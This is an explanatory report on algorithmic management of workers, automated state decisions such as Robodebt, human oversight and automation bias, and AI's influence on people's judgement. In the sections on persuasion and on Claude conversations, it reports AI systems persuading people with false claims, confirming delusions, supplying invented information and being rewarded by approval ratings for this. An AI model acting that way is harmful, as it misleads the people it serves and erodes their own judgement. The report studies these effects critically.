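| Share of firms using a tool to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |
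| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

These numbers are high partly because the definition is broad. A firm counts as a user if it has software that draws up shifts or logs working hours, even if a manager makes every important decision. The number of tools a firm uses is a better sign of how much has changed, and more than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, 55 per cent of American firms monitor workers' conversations. Across all six countries, fewer firms use tools that punish poor performance (14 per cent) than tools that reward good performance (23 per cent).

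Sixty per cent of the managers who used these tools thought their decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and more autonomy. In many ordinary firms, software seems to have strengthened managers rather than replaced them. Nearly two-thirds of users also had at least one worry. The most common worries were that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28 per cent), that they could not follow the software's logic (27 per cent) and that workers' health was poorly protected (27 per cent).

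More recent surveys suggest that the practice is spreading beyond deliveries and taxis. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* cites an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized European companies used AI or algorithmic management. La Notizia's *Lavoro sulle piattaforme online* reports a survey of 3,830 programmers, translators, teachers and others in 15 EU countries who find and do their work online. Most were highly educated, yet 43 per cent worked under the most intense form of algorithmic management.

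However, Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, surveyed 35 countries in 2024 and found that the share of workers with no influence over their working time was shrinking, according to Social Europe's *Four Decades of Data Reveal a European Workforce Transformed Beyond Recognition* (2026). Software can therefore take over decisions in some jobs while workers across the economy gain more say over their hours.

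### What happened to drivers' pay

Until 2023, Uber's British fares depended on time and distance, and the company kept a fixed share, first 20 and later 25 per cent. It then introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's fee separately for each trip. Binns and colleagues studied the change using records of more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, which 258 drivers had obtained from Uber under their legal right to their own data.

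The drivers' hourly pay, before fuel and other costs, fell after inflation. The size of the fall depends on what counts as work:

| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, leaving out waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall therefore came from longer waits, not from lower pay while driving. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. A British employment tribunal counted waiting as work, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision in 2021. Uber still pays only for the journey and the drive to the pickup, so having extra drivers on the road shortens passengers' waits and costs the company almost nothing.

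Uber says its cut has stayed stable, and on average it has. The mean was still 25 per cent per trip, but the median rose to 29 per cent, and on some trips Uber took more than half. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which lets it earn more without raising its average share. Two made-up trips show how:

| Passenger pays | Driver gets with a fixed 25% cut | Driver gets with a varying cut |
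|---|---|---|
| £10 | £7.50 | £9.50 (Uber takes 5%) |
| £40 | £30.00 | £22.00 (Uber takes 45%) |
| Total: £50 | £37.50 | £31.50 |

Uber's average cut per trip is 25 per cent in both cases, but it keeps £18.50 in the last column instead of £12.50. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour of driving rose 38 per cent, from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. They don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, and British retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the periods, so the real increase may have been much smaller.

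The change also made experience less useful, at least for a time. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a trip's pay from its distance, time of day and dozens of other features. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on trips in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored far below zero on trips in 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 on trips in 2024. Drivers could therefore in principle learn how the new system set pay, though each driver has only her own trips to learn from, and the model used data from many drivers.

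Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The records come from Uber's own systems, so the study is strong evidence of how the company divides fares. It is weaker evidence that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because the number of drivers, traffic and passenger demand also changed. The 258 drivers in the study were volunteers from about 100,000 British Uber drivers, and those with complaints may have been more willing to take part.

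In return, drivers can choose their own hours, which is a large benefit for a parent or a student, for example. *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by the former Uber economist Keith Chen and three colleagues, used the company's data to estimate that American drivers got more than twice as much benefit from this arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. But British drivers could already log on and off at will when Uber took a fixed cut, so this benefit doesn't justify hiding the passenger's fare.

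### Pace and injury in warehouses

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American trade unions, analysed the injury records that employers file with the government. In 2022 Amazon's warehouses had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.2 in other companies' warehouses. Monitoring is one possible reason, but Amazon also handles different goods, uses more robots and may record injuries differently.

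In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran remove some of those differences by comparing Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but about 77 per cent more minor ones. Robots bring the shelves to workers, which spares them miles of walking and some heavy lifting, but the workers then stand in one place and repeat the same movements, often to a higher target. The robots seem to account for both changes in injuries, though the employer could lower the target without removing them.

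Workers' accounts also suggest that the pace of work affects their health. In a 2023 survey by the University of Illinois Chicago of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers, 41 per cent said they had been injured at work, and 69 per cent said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. People in pain may have been more willing to respond, so the true shares could be lower. A US Senate committee reported in 2024 that Amazon's own staff had linked speed to injuries, but Amazon said a later internal review had found that analysis faulty.

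In Europe, a Eurofound study cited by Social Europe associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association can't show how much of the strain the software causes, because demanding employers may be more likely to buy it.

Workers don't always mind taking orders from a machine. In a field experiment at an Alibaba group warehouse in China, Bing Bai and colleagues had some workers get their tasks from a machine and others from a person. Those who used the machine thought the process was fairer and picked goods about 16 to 18 per cent faster. A worker who suspects her supervisor of giving friends the easy jobs has good reason to prefer a neutral program. The experiment lasted only a couple of weeks and tested only who handed out the tasks, so it is weak evidence about software that also sets targets and issues warnings.

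### Who decides the hours

Scheduling software forecasts how many customers will come and matches staff to the forecast. This can save a shop money on quiet afternoons, but its workers may learn their hours only a few days ahead or lose a shift at the last minute. Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett surveyed 27,792 hourly workers at 80 of the largest American retail and food companies. Those with unstable schedules slept worse, felt more distressed and were less happy. These problems were more strongly associated with unstable hours than with low pay.

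In an experiment published in 2018, Joan Williams and colleagues tested more stable schedules at the clothing company Gap. In randomly chosen stores, managers kept shifts more consistent from week to week, gave a core group of staff more reliable hours and let people swap shifts through an app. Sales rose by 7 per cent compared with the other stores. Much of the instability had come from head office's late changes to deliveries and promotions, not from customers. The stores changed several things at once, so we can't tell which raised sales. But the result counts against the claim that competition forces shops to make their workers' hours unpredictable, and it supports Acemoglu and Johnson's view that managers can choose how to use technology.

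### Losing an account

A platform can end someone's work by closing their account. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using software to suspend and remove European drivers between 2018 and 2022 without properly informing them. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* explains that the software flagged drivers for suspected fraud if, for example, they seemed to have taken an unnecessary detour. Uber is appealing, and says that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. According to the law firm Hunton's note *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, the regulator accepts that Uber has since changed its practices.

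Uber also argues that few people were affected, since only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions, and the threat of removal can influence drivers who keep their accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings.

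The campaign group Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the platforms later cleared nearly half of those. Only 127 workers responded, about 40 of whom reported being deactivated, so these shares are a rough guide at best. Even drivers who are later cleared lose fares while they are deactivated.

### What the European rules require

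The European Union adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 to limit this kind of power. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The law covers freelance websites as well as taxi and delivery apps, as long as they organise the work and use automated monitoring or decisions. Its main rules are:

- Only a person may suspend or dismiss a worker.
- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and explain how those systems evaluate them.
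- Workers can ask a person to review an important decision, and can contest it.
- Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before making major changes to these systems, and must give workers a private channel to talk to one another.
- If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

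The presumption of employment may matter most for pay, because employees are entitled to a minimum wage and sick pay. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that a worker's status depends more on how the work is done than on what the contract calls it. But the law firm Littler's guide, *EU Platform Work Directive*, notes that governments couldn't agree on common criteria for control and left most of the detail to each country. Couriers using the same app could therefore be employees in one country and self-employed in another.

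Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), which cites the news site EUobserver. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. The count of four slightly overstates the gap, since Spain and Belgium already had presumptions of employment, and Malta and Cyprus had laws giving platform workers employee status. But a directive binds only governments, so a courier in Germany generally can't use it against her platform until Germany passes a law.

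The directive's protections are also limited. Human approval protects a worker only if the person approving has the time and information to disagree. Explaining how the software sets pay doesn't raise the pay. The rules also don't cover warehouses, shops or offices with ordinary employees, although many of these use similar software. The European Commission has planned a Quality Jobs Act to extend some protections to them. The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU's push* reports that the consultation on the act covered more transparency about automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring.

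Consulting workers earlier might improve the systems themselves. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an experiment in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design of a new tool. They agreed on a version that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. The experiment recorded what the participants expected, not what a working system achieved, so it does not prove that consultation preserves productivity, although Social Europe presents it as proof.

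### How workers push back

Workers have found many ways around these systems. Drivers in London and New York told the researchers Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson that they had agreed to log off together so that the app would detect a shortage and raise fares. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that couriers near Chicago had hung phones in trees outside a Whole Foods shop, apparently so that the software would register them as closest and send them the orders. British drivers asked passengers what they had paid until Uber banned them from asking.

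Some of these tactics help all drivers, but others only move work from one person to another. A courier who hangs a phone in a tree gets orders that would have gone to someone waiting nearby. Collective action has achieved more. Uber's Dutch fine resulted from a complaint by 171 French drivers. A court in Bologna ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo had unlawfully given riders worse access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike.

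### Needed together but easy to replace

None of this evidence suggests that drivers or warehouse workers have become unnecessary. A ride-hail company without self-driving cars earns nothing if nobody drives. But software reduces how much the company loses when a particular worker leaves. London black-cab drivers traditionally had to memorise some 25,000 streets, whereas a satnav lets a newcomer start almost at once. Autor and Thompson describe this process, in which a machine takes over the expert part of a job and more people can then do the rest.

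In a survey of about 1,000 couriers in France, three-quarters said they rented someone else's account, at an average of €528 a month, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in France Need Protection as Regulations Take Shape* (2026). They earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, when the minimum wage was €11.65. The platform can send an order to an account largely regardless of who is riding, and many people are willing to pay for the chance to do the work. Software is only one reason they earn so little, because migrants who can't legally register in their own names have few alternatives.

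Amazon could replace almost any individual warehouse worker quickly, but it still needed a very large number of them. In 2021 the New York Times reported that the company was losing hourly workers at a rate of about 150 per cent a year. A leaked internal memo from the same year, which the news site Recode published in 2022, warned that Amazon could run out of people to hire for its American warehouses by 2024.

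Workers in this position have little bargaining power individually but could have a lot if they organised. That is harder for drivers than for factory workers, because drivers have no shared workplace and often don't know who their colleagues are. The private channel that the directive requires may therefore increase their bargaining power more than the right to an explanation does.

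## How far officials and individuals hand their decisions to algorithms

Drivers and warehouse staff follow software because their pay depends on it. Outside work, a government or bank may use an algorithm to make decisions about people, or people may ask an algorithm for advice. Either can weaken individual authority, but it is easy to mistake ordinary use for a loss of authority.

*Use* means that an algorithm plays some part in a decision. *Reliance* means that the decision would have been different without it. *Loss of authority* means that a person can no longer make or contest the decision in practice. A doctor who looks at a program's suggestion uses it, and if she changes her diagnosis because of it, she relies on it. She loses authority if her hospital forbids her to disagree, or if she forgets how to diagnose without the program.

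### Robodebt

Australia reduces many welfare benefits as a recipient's earnings rise, and calculates the reduction separately for each fortnight. Before the government started the Robodebt scheme in 2015, officials already compared the earnings recipients had reported with their yearly earnings in tax records. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, the scheme aimed to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread a person's yearly earnings evenly across the fortnights.

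Suppose a student claims a benefit for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. She was entitled to every payment. But the software spreads her A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have hidden earnings of A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$450 for each fortnight she claimed, or A$5,850 in total.

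Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, which students and casual workers rarely do. Peter Whiteford, a policy researcher quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, warned about the problem in 2017 and could hardly believe that officials were averaging incomes.

Officials had previously checked a mismatch with the employer before claiming a debt. That took staff time, and the scheme saved money by leaving the checking to recipients. They received a letter asking them to explain the difference, and anyone who didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips could end up with a debt based on the average. Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group, reprints passages in which the Royal Commission criticises this shift in the burden of proof, which meant people had to disprove debts the government had never proved.

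People contested these debts, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many cases. But the tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions and the department didn't appeal them, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case.

The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government then said it would stop raising debts based only on income averaging, and conceded in a test case that one such debt was unlawful. In a later class action, the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

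This was a clear loss of authority, and it didn't require advanced software or the kind of system Danaher worries about, which nobody can follow. The calculation was a simple division by 26. The people affected mainly lacked a way to challenge the method and stop the government from using it on everyone else.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks claims later. From 2013 it used a program that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

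Parents under investigation then had to prove they had paid their share of the childcare bill. The tax authority interpreted the law to mean that anyone who couldn't document the full contribution lost the whole benefit. For example, a mother who received €12,000 and owed a contribution of €2,000, but could prove only €1,800 of it, would have to repay all €12,000. Under a proportional rule, she would have to repay €1,200. The authority often stopped payments before parents could respond, and it refused payment plans to those it accused of intent or gross negligence.

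The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the case, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, lawmakers and judges had all failed these families. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

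The algorithm played a smaller part here than in Robodebt. It directed officials to certain parents, but the legal rule made the debts ruinous, and a fraud team also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Without the risk scores, the authority might have picked different parents and treated them just as harshly. Officials and judges kept the formal power to stop this, so the case is a warning against relying on human review alone.

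### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

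The ban covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA answered that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

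Under the ruling, actual reliance on the score matters more than who formally decides. The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much, and an applicant can't easily find out how often a bank departs from the score. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month, the court added that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data. A formula alone isn't a sufficient explanation, and a company that claims trade secrecy may have to show the details to a court or regulator.

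In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa and the digital-rights campaign group EDRi (2026) both read the proposal as a move away from a general ban. A few months later, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure.

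The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and negotiations can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Neither that note nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists Article 22 among the main changes. The existing rule is still in force.

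### Whether human overseers catch mistakes

Laws such as Article 22 treat a human decision-maker as a safeguard. The American researcher Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. He argues that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so requiring a person to check it gives false reassurance and makes it easier for governments to adopt bad software. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision may take the blame instead of the agency or the supplier. Green proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that its overseers can do what the policy expects of them.

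Experiments on automation bias support the first part of his argument. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

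Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those given accurate advice scored 85 per cent, while those given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73 per cent. In both experiments the doctors could ignore the advice, so the results show harmful reliance, not a loss of authority.

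People might defer to human experts as readily as to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments published in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. However, the civil servants took part soon after the childcare scandal, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

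Overseers can also catch errors when they have information of their own. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They could compare each score with what the caller had said and with the family's records. Under Robodebt, the government often claimed debts without anyone looking at a payslip, so no one could compare the average with what the person had actually earned.

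Green's objection is therefore strongest where overseers see little beyond the algorithm's output, and weaker where they know the case and have time to disagree.

### How well software can predict one person

Harari argues more broadly that algorithms could come to know us better than we know ourselves. He drew on a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, who used Facebook likes to predict how 86,220 volunteers had scored on a personality questionnaire. The predictions correlated at 0.56 with people's own answers, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgement. With about 300 likes, the computer judged personality roughly as accurately as a spouse did.

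The computer also predicted some facts about people's lives, such as drug use, better than their own personality scores did. But people generally know whether they take drugs, so this doesn't show that the computer's predictions were more accurate than people's knowledge of themselves.

Later events in a person's life were much harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 teams used nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of about 4,000 American families to predict outcomes when a child was 15. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in outcomes such as eviction and job loss. These models predicted only slightly better than a simple model that used four pieces of information.

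Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can now use them to build a "digital twin" meant to answer as a particular person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured a total of 164 outcomes on topics ranging from sharing news to applying for jobs.

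They scored accuracy by the size of the error. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
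| 14 facts such as age, sex and political party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 of the person's own answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model was about 75 per cent accurate, but one that had no information about the person did almost as well by giving typical answers. The 500 answers improved the correlation, though a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

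An earlier project had more encouraging results with twins built from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of her answers and her twin matched 68 per cent of them, the twin would score 0.85. On a standard survey of American attitudes, twins scored 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with extra survey answers. A model given only demographic facts already scored 0.74. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the twins scored 0.66.

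The two projects used different questions, which may explain much of the gap. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier interviews may have covered some of the same topics as the survey, and that well-known survey questions may have been in the models' training data. Their own questions were new. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality scores from people's writing or from a summary of their personality. Many models' predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but it succeeded only in certain cases.

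None of these tests supports Harari's strong claim. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score on most of the tests couldn't confirm the claim, because the tests use the person's own answers as the correct ones.

The weaker claim, that institutions will act on such predictions, doesn't require the predictions to be accurate for each person. A bank can profit from a credit score that is right on average even if the score leads it to refuse thousands of reliable borrowers. The score's inaccuracy gives these applicants no more power to contest it.

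### Persuasion without intimate knowledge

An algorithm can also influence people without predicting them well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in a text chat and then rate it again. They compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

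| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers.

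AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether tailoring a message to someone's personality helps. That weakens the link Harari makes between influencing people and understanding them, but an algorithm could still be dangerous if it persuades people without understanding them.

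False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. These results are worrying, whereas changing your mind after hearing good evidence is a normal use of your own judgement.

AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's views permanently, though the experiments didn't test daily conversations with AI. The experiments show that AI can influence a decision, but they don't show that people lose the ability to decide.

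### People who ask an assistant what to do

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that the influence usually began with the user. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

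| Possible harm | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user routinely hands moral judgements to Claude | None detected |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for the other two was rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

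Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest and tell them when to send it. Others sent messages it had drafted and regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users asked for verdicts or instructions and came back for more, and Claude rarely imposed them.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also gave higher ratings when they had adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Training an assistant only to win immediate approval could therefore encourage some of this behaviour. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, the model that Anthropic uses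 to score Claude's answers neither encouraged nor discouraged it much.

The percentages are rough. Claude classified the conversations, and in the accuracy check its rating counted as close if it was within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The researchers couldn't follow anyone across conversations, so they would have missed most later regret. The problem became more common during 2025 in conversations that users rated, but the mix of users who leave ratings may also have changed.

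The definition also differs from the usual meaning of authority in this debate, because it counts a prisoner as empowered if he sees his situation clearly and acts on his values, even though guards control his day. So the study shows frequent use and occasional heavy reliance. A few users who said they couldn't make decisions without Claude may have lost some authority, but most users could close the chat and decide for themselves.

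### Whether skills disappear

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill after software starts helping them comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall doesn't reflect a lack of basic training. But patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is a short time to judge a lasting loss of skill.

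A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
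|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, which is good evidence that advice can improve decisions. Their results were also better afterwards than before, largely because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps did few colonoscopies in the last phase. This difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The changes among experienced doctors were small enough to be due to chance.

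The trial was small, and some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, but its results still make a large, general loss of skill less likely. Learning with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

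Losing a skill doesn't always reduce someone's authority. Most people can't navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation still takes them where they want to go. A doctor's ability to spot growths matters more, because she needs it to notice when software has missed one.

### People who reject algorithms

In a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and therefore some mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave people's mistakes more easily. This is close to the opposite of what we would expect if people kept deferring to any algorithm that usually worked, as Harari predicts.

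Officials can also resist relying on an algorithm, even when the law requires them to consider its advice. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found that judges released more people at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

Rejecting an algorithm preserves a person's authority but can lead to worse decisions. In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

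People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers. Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that participants who could change a forecast only slightly were about as willing to use the model as those who could change it much more. A company or government could therefore win people's consent by giving them a small say while the algorithm made most of the decision.

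## Whether governments look after people only when they need them

People could lose their wages and much of their say over decisions but still keep their votes, schools and hospitals. The most pessimistic forecasters expect them to lose these too, arguing that governments look after people only while they need their work, taxes or military service. Political scientists have studied many of the historical cases that could support or refute this claim. Their findings often point to fear as the motive instead, since a ruler who doesn't need people's labour may still worry about what they could do to him.

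### Governments that live on oil

Oil states come closest to a test of whether governments look after people only when they need them. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) credits the economist Hossein Mahdavy with giving the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in 1970. Mahdavy argued that a government with a large income from abroad doesn't need to raise taxes and so is less accountable to its citizens. Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that later writers reversed the old slogan about taxation to "no representation without taxation".

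Ross looked at 114 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or when they later became independent. By 2006, none with a high oil income had successfully become a democracy. He also cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. Most studies suggest that oil helps existing autocracies survive, but it is much less clear whether it also weakens democracies.

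Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between relying on natural resources and authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries that rely on oil may be autocratic for some other reason, such as weak institutions that also stopped other industries from developing. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their tests suggested the opposite.

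Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and gave two reasons for the disagreement. One is the choice of comparison. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. Oil looks harmless if we compare the oil state with its own past, but not if we compare it with the other countries. Something like this happened after the 1970s, when oil states became slightly more democratic and other countries became much more so.

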